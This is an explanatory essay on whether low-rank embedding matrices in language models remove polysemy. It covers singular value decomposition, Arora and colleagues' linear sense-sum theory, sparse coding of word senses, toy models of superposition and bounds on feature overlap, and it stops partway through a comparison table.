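# Low-rank embedding matrices in language models and whether they remove polysemy

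## Embedding matrices, rank and the different things called ambiguity

A language model predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token can be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. One table, the input embedding matrix, supplies a vector for every token, and a second table, the output matrix, turns the model's final vector into one score per token. Both tables have many more rows than columns. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its rows span, so the rank of each table cannot exceed its number of columns.

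Many words have several meanings, and a model has to fit all of them, along with much else, into vectors with a limited number of dimensions. If the vectors mix meanings, would reducing the embedding matrix to a much lower rank, even one, force each word to have a single clear meaning, or would it only discard information? Answering this takes some linear algebra and some care with the word "ambiguous", which linguists and neural network researchers apply to different things.

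### One token's path through a model

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because it is small and its design is public. It has a vocabulary of V = 50,257 tokens, vectors of d = 768 numbers, and 12 layers, according to *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026), an account of retraining it from random weights.

Suppose the text contains the word "bank". A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, replaces the word with a whole-number ID. In GPT-2, this ID can be represented as a vector of 50,257 entries, all zero except for a 1 in the entry that matches the ID (a "one-hot" vector). Multiplying that vector by the V by d input embedding matrix picks out a single row. In practice, the model skips the multiplication and reads the row directly. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes the matrix as a look-up table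 from IDs to vectors. The row for "bank" is a list of 768 numbers, to which GPT-2 adds a second vector of the same length that marks the token's position in the text.

The row for "bank" is the same in "the bank of the Thames" and "the bank raised its rates", because the lookup doesn't use the neighbouring words. The layers add that context. Each layer has an attention step, which carries information from earlier positions to the current one, and a feed-forward network (usually called an MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector already there. The vector at one position after a given layer is the hidden state, and the running sum that passes from layer to layer is also called the "residual stream". *Rethinking Weight Tying* (2026) writes the series of vectors, all of length d, as f₀, f₁, …, f_m, where f₀ is the looked-up row and f_m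 is the vector that the model uses for its prediction.

The output matrix W, again V by d, takes the final hidden state h and gives each token a score, its logit. The logit of token i is the inner product of h with row i of W, so that all the logits together are z = Wh. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A token scores high when its row is long and points in roughly the same direction as h. The model fetches only the rows it needs from the input table, but it uses the whole output table to score the full vocabulary at every step (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026, *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*).

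GPT-2 uses one matrix for both input and output embeddings, which is called weight tying. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, list Gemma as another tied model and Llama 3 and OLMo 2 as untied ones. The Qwen3 family ties the matrices in its smaller models but not in its larger ones. In an untied model, a token's input and output vectors may have little relation to each other. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that they were largely orthogonal, or close to right angles, across several such models. "The vector for *bank*" can therefore mean either the input or the output vector, so any rule about rank has to specify which matrix it constrains.

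V is much larger than d in all commonly used language models. Kadav and colleagues list both sizes for 23 model families. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 201,088 rows of width 2,880, Qwen3.5-4B has 248,320 of width 2,560, and DeepSeek-V3, an unusually wide model, has 129,280 of width 7,168. Across the list, the ratio of rows to columns ranges from about 10 to 125. Embedding matrices can also contain a large share of a model's parameters. They account for 31% in GPT-2 small and over 73% in Pythia 70M, a small research model that Lopardo and colleagues use as an example.

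### Rank, and the closest matrix of lower rank

GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so their one-hot vectors span 50,257 dimensions. The rows of its embedding matrix span at most 768 dimensions, because each row is a vector with 768 entries. In general, a V by d matrix with V larger than d has rank at most d.

Similar limits on rank exist further inside the model. Based on the sizes in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), each attention head in Pythia-70m has a 512 by 64 query matrix, so its rank cannot exceed 64. Every matrix has a rank limit, and a low-rank constraint on an embedding matrix lowers it from d to a smaller number r.

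A matrix small enough to check by hand shows what the tightening does. Take a made-up vocabulary of three tokens with vectors of length two: river = (1, 0), money = (0, 1), bank = (2, 2). The rank is 2. The row for "bank" is twice "river" plus twice "money", so it adds no new direction. This matrix splits into two pieces:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\2&2\end{pmatrix}
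+
\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\0&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

Every row of the left-hand piece is a multiple of (1, 1), and every row of the right-hand piece is a multiple of (1, −1). Each piece has rank one, since a rank-one matrix is exactly a matrix whose rows all lie along one line. One can split a matrix into rank-one pieces in endless ways. The singular value decomposition is the split in which the row directions of the pieces are perpendicular to each other, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are, and so are the column directions, here (1, 1, 4) and (1, −1, 0). It orders the pieces by weight. The weight of a piece, its singular value, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries: 3 for the left-hand piece and 1 for the right-hand one. For a larger matrix E the general form is

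$$E = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, unit column vectors u and unit row directions v. The number of non-zero singular values is the rank. (Trained matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero, and for that reason researchers also use graded measures called effective rank.)

Carl Eckart and Gale Young proved in 1936 that the best way to lower a matrix's rank to r is to keep the r pieces with the largest singular values and drop the rest. No other matrix of rank r or less has a smaller error, measured as the sum of squared differences from the original over all entries. This error equals the sum of the squared singular values of the dropped pieces. In the example, the best rank-one approximation is the left-hand piece, with an error of 1. Setting the second column to zero also gives rank one, but with an error of 5.

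After the approximation, the row for "bank" is still (2, 2), but the rows for "river" and "money", which were perpendicular, are now both (½, ½). The approximation retains nine tenths of the total squared weight but no longer distinguishes "river" from "money". Eckart and Young's theorem concerns only total error, so finding out which distinctions between tokens are lost requires checking the rows.

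Conversely, a rank-one part of an output matrix can be large and still make no difference to the model's predictions. Kadav and colleagues start from the fact that subtracting the same vector a from every row of the matrix changes no prediction. The subtracted part has rank one because all its rows are equal. Subtracting it lowers every logit by the same amount, a·h, which the softmax cancels.

### Polysemy, homonymy, word pieces and polysemantic neurons

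Linguists distinguish polysemy from homonymy. *Polysemy* (Haber and Poesio, 2024) defines a polysemous word as one with several distinct but related interpretations. *Polysemy through the lens of psycholinguistic variables* (Bruera, Zamani and Poesio, 2024) gives the example of "newspaper", which is an organisation when somebody manages it and an object when somebody opens it. Homonyms have unrelated meanings that happen to share a form, like the bank of a river and a bank that lends money. Work on language models often uses "polysemy" for both. The difference matters for any promise of one meaning per word. Success with "bank" would mean two separate words that share a spelling, but the senses of "newspaper" belong together, and it is hard to say which of them a cleaned-up vector should keep.

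Many tokens are only pieces of words, which creates another kind of ambiguity that dictionaries don't list. The piece "the" can occur inside "they" and "either" (*Defragmenting Language Models*, 2026), so a model has to use the neighbouring pieces to work out which word it is reading. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) splits words that normally form a single token to study how models do this. When Llama 2 7B received "advanced" as "ad" plus "vanced", its predictions stayed close to those for the intact word. When it received "advance" plus "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet" as continuations, apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Across twelve models, reassembling the words took between one and ten early layers. The input row for "d" is looked up before any of these layers run, so a rule that gave every token one meaning would still not give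 every word one meaning.

Polysemanticity, by contrast, is a property of neurons. A neuron here is a unit in the middle of an MLP that outputs a single number, and it is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, from an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cases like this led Anthropic (2023) to conclude that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The cat-and-car neuron involves no ambiguous word, and a model whose neurons each responded to only one kind of thing would still have to process sentences about both kinds of bank.

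Researchers can mistake polysemy for polysemanticity when they measure neurons. If a neuron fires for "bank" in both senses, a standard metric counts it as mixing two concepts, though it may only be detecting the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this on 407 ambiguous words in nine models of 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared neuron activity for sentence pairs that shared a word with different meanings and for pairs that shared a meaning with different words. The shared word produced more overlap in all nine models, so some of what researchers have counted as polysemanticity is a response to spelling.

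In superposition, a model represents more features than its vector space has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction. When there are more directions than dimensions, they cannot all be perpendicular, so they overlap slightly, and reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. This is called interference.

Superposition is the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, but it is a disputed hypothesis and not a synonym for polysemanticity. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its canonical examples, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated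 concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Some of the disagreement is about how to count concepts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, observe that whether a neuron is labelled polysemantic can depend on what one takes a single concept to be.

All of this concerns MLP neurons, whereas embedding rows and hidden states are in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, doubts superposition in the neurons but still expects something like it in the residual stream. One could therefore agree with the critics about neurons and still hold that word vectors contain overlapping directions.

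### The proposal and its three readings

The proposal starts from those overlapping directions. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes the token "Apple" as holding its fruit and company meanings as two superposed directions. More generally, *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) models a hidden state as a weighted sum of feature directions, h = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_F w_F. If the number of features F is larger than d, different mixtures can add up to the same vector, so the vector alone does not determine which mixture produced it. In this model, meanings blur because there are too many directions for the size of the space. Removing all but one direction would leave nothing to overlap, so perhaps a single clean meaning would remain.

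The same paper, however, associates the clean case with a matrix of *full* rank, one that gives each feature its own neuron. This is not yet a contradiction, because the columns of that matrix are features, whereas the rows of an embedding matrix are tokens. But a proposal to "make it rank one" has to specify which matrix it means, and there are at least three candidates.

If GPT-2's embedding matrix had rank one, all 50,257 of its rows would be multiples of one shared vector. The matrix could then be described by that vector and one multiplier per token, which is 51,025 numbers instead of 38.6 million. The embeddings of two tokens could differ only in their multipliers.

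**A rank-one matrix for each word** requires a different kind of model, one that represents each word by its own matrix, such as a density matrix, which is a weighted mixture of the word's senses. The rank of that matrix describes one word and has no bearing on how much the word differs from others. Ordinary language models instead give each token a single row of the embedding matrix. Any non-zero row, treated as a one-row matrix, has rank one, however many senses the word has.

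**Rank-one parts of a larger matrix.** On this reading, "rank one" describes the unit of analysis and doesn't constrain the model, so the matrix keeps whatever rank training gave it. The parts add up to the original matrix, so nothing is lost, and the hope is that each part, taken alone, carries one meaning. In the three-token example, the part with rows along (1, −1) has "river" at one end, "money" at the other and "bank" at zero, which looks much like a feature. The singular value decomposition is only one way to choose such parts, and it makes them perpendicular for algebraic reasons, not semantic ones.

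## How one word vector holds several senses

The single row for "bank" serves sentences about loans and sentences about rivers. For an older and simpler kind of word vector, there is a fairly precise account of how this works. Arora, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the vector of an ambiguous word is close to a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have had as separate words. They call this the linearity assertion. For "tie", which can be a piece of clothing, a drawn match or an act of fastening, it reads:

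$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie1}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie2}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie3}}$$

The claim concerns static word vectors, which methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn from which words occur near each other in a large body of text. These methods produce only a table with one vector per word, with no later layers to adjust a word's vector to the sentence it appears in.

Trask, Michalak and Liu (2015), in *SENSE2VEC*, had already called this mixture of meanings in a word vector a superposition, and they regarded it as a defect. When they listed the nearest neighbours of "apple", they got "iphone", "ipad", "microsoft" and other technology words, but no fruit. The linearity assertion suggests that the fruit sense could still be in the vector, with a weight too small to affect which words are nearest.

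### Why the senses add up

The argument starts from a simple model of how text arises. At each moment a topic vector c represents what the text is about, and word w appears with a probability proportional to exp(c · v_w), so words whose vectors point roughly along c are likely. The topic drifts slowly, which means that the words in a short window share nearly the same c. (The formula is the softmax of a language model's output layer, with c in place of the hidden state.)

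Now suppose that somebody sees only the word w and has to guess the topic. If topic vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, and under a further assumption about how the probabilities normalise, the best guess is a fixed matrix times v_w. Seeing a whole window of words leads to a similar guess, a different fixed matrix times the average of the words' vectors. Averaging this second guess over all windows that contain w should give about the same answer as the first, since both estimate the typical topic when w is present. Equating the two and solving for v_w gives Theorem 1:

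$$v_w \approx A\,u_w$$

Here u_w is the average context of w, which is the mean of the word vectors in a window, averaged over all windows that contain w. The matrix A is the same for every word.

Theorem 2 follows almost at once. Take two words that occur f₁ and f₂ times, and replace every occurrence of either with one new word w. The windows around w are simply the old windows of both words pooled together, so its average context is a mixture of their average contexts in proportion to the counts. A linear map preserves such a mixture, and therefore

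$$v_w \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\,v_1 + \frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\,v_2$$

No step requires the learning method to detect that w has two senses.

Suppose "bank" occurs 400 times, 300 times about money and 100 times about rivers. Let the money sense have the vector (0, 1) and the river sense (1, 0). Then

$$v_{\text{bank}} \approx \tfrac34(0,1) + \tfrac14(1,0) = (0.25,\ 0.75)$$

This vector has a cosine of 0.95 with the money direction and 0.32 with the river direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A list of its nearest neighbours would therefore consist of money words, much like the list for "apple", even though the river sense contributes a quarter. With a split of 99 to 1, the river coordinate would be 0.01, which is too small to distinguish from the errors introduced by training and by the approximations in both theorems.

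How quickly a sense's weight falls as the sense gets rarer depends on the learning method. In the paper's first version, from 2016, Arora and colleagues used vectors fitted to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts and found much more even weights. The more common word of a merged pair kept a weight of about 1, and the rarer word had a weight of roughly 1 − 0.5 log₁₀(f₁/f₂). That is 0.76 when the more common word is 3 times as frequent, and 0.15 when it is 50 times as frequent, compared with 0.02 from the formula in Theorem 2.

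Embedding methods based on co-occurrence measure how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, and use the log of that ratio as the score. Merging the river sense of "bank" into a word a hundred times as frequent divides the ratio for "creek" and "bank" by a hundred, but lowers its natural log by only about 4.6. The score drops by the same amount for every word that occurs with the river sense, so the differences between those words' scores don't change.

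### Tests on merged words and on real ones

The clothing sense of "tie" has no spelling of its own, so nobody can look up its true vector. Pseudowords avoid this problem. A pseudoword is an artificial word made by merging two ordinary words, such as "make" and "take", so the original text shows which word is correct at each occurrence. *Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing* describes the technique, which researchers first used to test programs that identify word senses. Pseudowords also help test the linearity assertion, because the two original words have their own vectors in the unmerged text, and researchers can compare the sum of those vectors with the pseudoword's vector.

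In the 2016 version of their paper, Arora and colleagues merged random pairs of words, turning each pair into one new word. They deleted the pair's vectors, kept all the others and learned a vector for the new word. This vector lay very close to the plane spanned by the two original vectors, with an average cosine of 0.97. It was therefore close to a weighted sum of the two, but the test allowed any weights. The 2018 version also tested the weights by comparing the learned vector with the weighted sum that Theorem 2 predicts. For GloVe vectors, the cosine was about 0.91 when they merged 10 pairs and 0.77 when they merged 30,000.

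The square of a cosine gives the share of a vector's squared length that lies along the other direction, so the prediction accounts for about 83% in the first case and 59% in the second. Some decline was expected, because merging 30,000 pairs uses 60,000 of the roughly 68,000 words in the vocabulary. Nearly every word in a window is then an artificial blend, a harsher condition than occurs in any natural language.

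A randomly chosen pair of merged words resembles a homonym such as "bank" more than a word such as "newspaper", whose senses share many neighbouring words. The 2016 proof assumes that the merged words have almost no neighbours in common. For real ambiguous words, the 2018 version used WordNet, a hand-built database of English word senses, and measured how close each word's vector came to the space spanned by vectors for its listed senses. The cosines were 0.72 to 0.76. A random direction in 300 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.1 with a space spanned by three or four vectors, although that is a lenient comparison because real word vectors have a good deal in common with one another. Between 42% and 48% of the squared length lies outside the space spanned by the sense vectors. A sum of sense vectors is a decent first approximation for real words, but clearly a worse one than for a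 few merged pairs.

Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019), an independent group, tested real senses with far more data. In *Probing for Semantic Classes*, they used Wikipedia links to label noun mentions with one of 34 broad classes. A mention of "apple" that linked to the company was labelled an organisation, and one that linked to the fruit was labelled a food. They trained ordinary word vectors on this text, and also a separate vector for each word in each class. From the separate vectors they built two sums for every word, one weighted by frequency, as in Theorem 2, and one with equal weights. They then trained classifiers to predict all of a word's classes from a single vector.

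Their score is the F1 measure, which combines missed classes and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result. With 300-dimensional word2vec-style vectors and their best classifier, the results were:

| Vector given to the classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| Frequency-weighted sum of the senses | 0.752 |
| Ordinary learned word vector | 0.787 |
| Equal-weight sum of the senses | 0.832 |

The learned vectors fall between the two sums, so real training gives rare senses more weight than their share of the text but less than equal weight. This evidence is indirect because it compares what a classifier can extract from the vectors, not their directions, but it fits the disagreement between the two versions of Arora and colleagues' paper.

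An equal-weight sum mixes the same senses in the same number of dimensions as a frequency-weighted sum, yet the classifier recovers many more classes from it. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues conclude that the main problem is rare senses, not ambiguity itself. For ordinary word vectors, recognition drops sharply once a class accounts for less than about 30% of a word's uses, so the river sense in the 3 to 1 example would already be hard to recognize. A sense's contribution to a sum is its weight times the length of its vector, so the river sense may be weakened further if its vector is also shorter. *On the Curious Case of $\ell_2$ norm of Sense Embeddings* (2022) found that when senses have their own vectors, the more frequent sense tends to have the longer one.

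Equal-weight sums did worst, however, on a task that required classifying a name by its type in a particular sentence. With one of these sums, the classifier labeled "Friday" a location in a sentence about an announcement, because "Friday" is also part of a place name, Friday Mountain.

### Recovering the senses with sparse coding

The "bank" vector (0.25, 0.75) equals three quarters of (0, 1) plus a quarter of (1, 0), and also half of (0.5, 0.5) plus half of (0, 1). Since different mixtures can give the same vector, nobody could work out the senses of a word like "tie" from its vector alone.

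Other words supply the missing information. The clothing sense of "tie" occurs in the same kind of text as "trousers" and "blouse", so one direction for the clothing topic could appear in the sums for all of them. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for a single set of shared directions from which they could rebuild about 60,000 word vectors, using only a few directions for each word:

$$v_w = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_{w,j} A_j + \eta_w, \qquad \text{at most } k \text{ of the } \alpha_{w,j} \text{ non-zero}$$

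The A_j are the shared directions, called atoms of discourse, and η_w is whatever the sum leaves unexplained. Fitting this sum is a sparse coding problem. Finding the exact optimum is intractable in general, but the k-SVD algorithm usually does well. It starts with randomly chosen word vectors as provisional directions and alternates two steps. First it picks the best few directions for each word. Then it revises each direction in turn by taking the words that use it and finding the best rank-one fit to what the other directions leave unexplained.

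The best results came with k = 5 and about m = 2,000 directions, for vectors of 300 dimensions. Rerunning the algorithm from different random starts supported the choice of 2,000. About two thirds of the directions came back nearly unchanged, and merging several runs gave a set of about the same size. The coefficients were almost always positive, although the method doesn't require this. That makes sense if a word's contexts reflect the topics it occurs in and not the topics it is absent from.

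One can see what a direction stands for by listing the words closest to it. These are the five directions that the method found for "tie" and the five for "spring":

| "tie" | "spring" |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowers, flowering |
| wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
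| operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

The method found the metal coil, the stream and the season under "spring", even though it had only the finished vectors and no dictionary or original text. But the directions do not match the senses one to one. Two of the directions for "tie" concern sport, the season sense of "spring" is spread over three, and opera has no obvious connection with "tie". Arora and colleagues note that the last one or two directions are often mistakes. Of the five directions for "bank", one is near "hsbc" and "citibank" and another is near "river" and "tributaries", but the other three are near "believe" and "own", "masjid" and "bazar", and "hermetic" and "occult". About a tenth of all the directions meant nothing in particular, and some reflected oddities of Wikipedia, such as the user names of its editors.

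Sparse coding recovers about 2,000 directions from 300-dimensional word vectors, almost seven per dimension. A singular value decomposition of the same table could give at most 300 row directions, all perpendicular. The 2,000 directions overlap, and sparse coding can tell them apart only because each word uses so few of them. Each direction multiplied by its column of coefficients is a rank-one matrix, so sparse coding writes the table as a sum of about 2,000 rank-one matrices plus an error, even though the table's rank is at most 300. The rank of a table of word vectors therefore doesn't limit how many meanings can be read from it.

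### The police line-up

To measure the method's success, Arora and colleagues devised a test modelled on a police line-up. They took 200 ambiguous words with a total of 704 senses and had college students describe each sense with eight related words. For the tool sense of "axe", these were "handle", "harvest", "cutting", "split", "tool", "wood", "battle" and "chop". The method is given a word and 20 senses, some belonging to that word and the rest drawn at random from other words, and has to pick out the word's own senses.

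When the method picked four senses per word, 65% of its picks were right, and it found 75% of the true senses. Random picks would score about 18% and 20%. Because the words have 3.5 senses on average, even the best possible four picks per word would be at most 88% right overall. Still, the method averaged more than one wrong pick and nearly one missed sense per word. Among graduate students who took the same test, non-native English speakers did about as well as the method, and native speakers did better.

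The score is an imperfect measure of what a single vector contains, because the method also used the directions for a word's inflected forms, such as its plural or past tense, which gave it 10 to 20 candidates per word. The method worked better for nouns than for other parts of speech. The line-up also supplies the possible answers, which makes it easier than listing a word's senses from scratch.

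### Do the rows of a language model add up in the same way?

The derivation does not automatically apply to a modern language model. In the static methods, a word's vector alone must account for the words that appear near it. In a language model, the input row is only the starting point for many layers of computation, and Theorem 1 does not describe what the row must provide to those layers. Svozil (2025), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, restates the frequency-weighted sum for "bank" and adds that a transformer need not follow this sum when it builds a different vector for each occurrence of the word.

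The output matrix is a more promising candidate. Its rows enter a softmax through an inner product, as word vectors do in the topic model, and the row for "bank" has to give a high score both after "the central" and after "the river". A sum of two directions would do that. But a language model also learns its hidden states, which don't drift slowly like the topic in the topic model, and it could produce both high scores by moving the hidden states toward the row.

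There is good evidence that the input rows of language models carry meaning. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) compared distances between the input rows of two open models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, with human ratings of word similarity and with distances between GloVe vectors. The correlations approached their final level early in training. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025) sorted the input rows of RoBERTa, a model from 2019, into 200 clusters and found that 67 clearly grouped words by meaning, such as body parts, clothing and musical terms. Neither study tests whether a word's row is a sum of vectors for its senses, because a similarity rating gives one number per pair of words, whatever their senses, and the clustering put every token into exactly one group.

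Theory makes it plausible that a word's vector is a sum of vectors for its senses. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) uses word co-occurrence statistics to derive a related regularity, the one behind "king minus man plus woman is close to queen", and notes that similar linear structure appears in large language models. Sparse autoencoders, a successor to sparse coding, are also used on these models. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) tests whether they separate an ambiguous word's meanings in different contexts, which is a different question from how the word's fixed row in the embedding matrix is composed.

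Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) came closest to running a pseudoword test in a transformer in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on recipes and children's stories in which they had merged up to 50 pairs of dissimilar words, such as "marmelade" and "structure" into "structalade". The models' middle layers separated the two senses. When the context didn't disambiguate them, the internal vectors leaned toward the more frequent word, as a frequency-weighted sum would. Regneri and colleagues found no difference in the input embeddings as the number of merged words grew, but they measured only overall properties of the embedding table, such as how widely its vectors spread. They could not have compared a merged word's row with a sum of the original words' rows, because the tokenizer split the invented words into several pieces and they had no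 rows of their own.

No published study seems to have tested the linearity assertion directly on the token rows of a current model. Such a test would take little compute. One could replace two single-token words in a text with one unused vocabulary entry, train only that entry's row on the altered text, and measure how far the row lies from the plane spanned by the two words' original rows.

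## How superposition stores more features than dimensions

A vector that mixes several word senses is useful only if later steps can separate them. Hidden states raise the same problem on a larger scale, because a few thousand dimensions have to carry grammar, topic, names and much else. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) investigates how this can work by training networks small enough to inspect completely.

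### A network that compresses and reconstructs

Each network receives N numbers, compresses them into d numbers, where d is smaller than N, and tries to reconstruct the original N. An input number xᵢ gives the strength of one feature. It is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The compression uses a d by N matrix W, in which column Wᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i. (In an embedding matrix, the corresponding vectors are rows.) The reconstruction uses the same matrix, transposed:

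$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The vector b contains one learned offset per feature, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared error. Each feature counts in proportion to an importance Iᵢ, which the experimenter sets:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The diagonal entry of WᵀW for feature i is the squared length of Wᵢ, which is the share of xᵢ that comes back in the output. The off-diagonal entry Wᵢ·Wⱼ is the interference, the amount of feature j that leaks into the output for feature i.

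Without the ReLU, storing more than d features would never pay. The loss of such a linear network behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum falls when a feature gets a vector of length one, and the second rises with every overlap. In a linear network, adding an extra feature never lowers the first sum by more than its overlaps raise the second. The network therefore gives perpendicular directions to the d most important features and drops the others, however sparse the features are. Keeping only the largest components of a singular value decomposition has much the same effect.

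When only one feature is active, a negative overlap pushes another feature's output below zero, and the ReLU sets that output to zero, which removes the error. A negative offset can do the same for a small positive overlap, although it also weakens the active feature's output. Interference then causes most of its error when several features are active at once, which happens less often as the features get sparser.

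Elhage and colleagues saw this in networks with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. With dense data, the network stored the two most important features at right angles, each in its own dimension, and did not store the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs. Each pair shared a dimension, with its members pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five features in directions that formed a pentagon.

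### Two features on one line

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through this case for two independent features, each on with probability p and otherwise off. The first feature has weight +1 and the second has weight −1, so the stored value is h = x₁ − x₂. The reconstructed features are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

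| x₁ | x₂ | h | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 |

Only the last row goes wrong. It occurs with probability p² and gets both features wrong, so the expected squared error is 2p². A network that stored the first feature perfectly and always output zero for the second would have an error of p. If each feature is on 1% of the time, sharing the line gives an error of 0.0002, against 0.01 for dropping a feature. Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half. (A better version of the second network would output the dropped feature's average value instead of zero, which lowers the threshold to one third.)

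A purely linear reconstruction does much worse. It recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, because half of the variation in h comes from the other feature. Superposition on a line therefore depends on the nonlinear step that follows.

When the features differ in importance, sharing is better over a smaller range of p. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has a smaller importance I, sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)p² and dropping the second feature gives a loss of Ip. Sharing is better only when p is below I/(1 + I), which is about 9% for I = 0.1. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each of many combinations of importance and sparsity. They found the same three outcomes for the second feature, with abrupt boundaries between them.

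Ambiguous words are difficult for this code. Suppose one end of the line stood for rivers and the other for money. A row for "bank" that contained both senses equally would be at zero, the same as a word with neither. Superposition works when features rarely occur together, but an ambiguous word's fixed row has to contain its senses at once.

More dimensions make such collisions rarer but do not rule them out. Three features fit into a plane as vectors 120 degrees apart, and a ReLU can exactly recover any one that is active alone. If all three are equally active, their vectors add up to zero, and the result is indistinguishable from an empty input. Shi and colleagues, following a definition from earlier in 2026, therefore count overlapping directions as superposition only if a decoder can recover the features to a stated accuracy.

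### The smallest possible overlap

Once N is larger than d, N vectors of length one in d dimensions cannot all be perpendicular to each other, though they can come close when d is large. Lloyd Welch proved in 1974 how small their largest overlap can be. The overlap between two such vectors is their inner product, which is also their cosine, and the largest overlap in the set obeys

$$\max_{i\neq j}\lvert w_i\cdot w_j\rvert \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d\,(N-1)}}$$

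The proof uses the N by N matrix of all the inner products. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues add up to N. The rank is at most d, so at most d eigenvalues are non-zero. The squared entries of the matrix add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and this sum is smallest, at N²/d, when the d eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the N ones on the diagonal and averaging over the other N(N − 1) entries gives a mean squared overlap of at least (N − d)/(d(N − 1)). The largest squared overlap is at least the mean, so it has the same lower bound.

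For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the bound is about 0.036 at d = 768, 0.25 at d = 16 and exactly 1 at d = 1. The proof uses the rank of the set of vectors, not the number of entries in each vector, so an embedding matrix with 768 columns but a rank of 16 has the same bound as one with 16 columns.

At low rank, the largest overlap is larger than these figures. Vectors can reach the bound only if every pair overlaps equally, which is impossible when N exceeds d(d + 1)/2. That limit is 136 vectors for 16 dimensions, and 50,257 vectors would need at least 317 dimensions. In two dimensions the bound is 0.71, but some pair of 50,257 lines through one point must be less than 0.004 degrees apart, so the largest overlap is practically 1.

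A related measure treats dimensions as a budget that features share. The capacity of feature i compares the squared length of its own vector with its overlaps with all the vectors, including itself:

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature's capacity is 1 if it is perpendicular to all others, 1/2 if it belongs to an opposite pair, 2/3 in a triangle and 2/5 in a pentagon. The capacities of all features sum to at most the rank of W. If each GPT-2 token counts as one feature, a rank of 768 leaves an average of 0.015 dimensions per token, and lowering the rank reduces this average proportionally. Shi and colleagues caution that capacity is purely geometric and doesn't measure how accurately anyone can read a feature.

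### How many features a linear readout can recover

Small overlaps can still add up. If ten features are active and each leaks 0.05 into an eleventh, the eleventh appears half on. The number of features a vector can usefully hold therefore depends on how many are active together and how the next step reads them. A transformer layer begins with linear maps, so researchers are particularly interested in what one fixed linear map can recover.

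Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds for this case. They consider N features, of which at most k are active at once with strengths between −1 and 1, and they require every feature to come back with an error below ε. Up to constant factors that depend on ε, the results compare as follows with the classical ones for nonlinear reading:

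| How the features are read | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|
| A nonlinear search for the sparsest explanation | k log(N/k) are enough |
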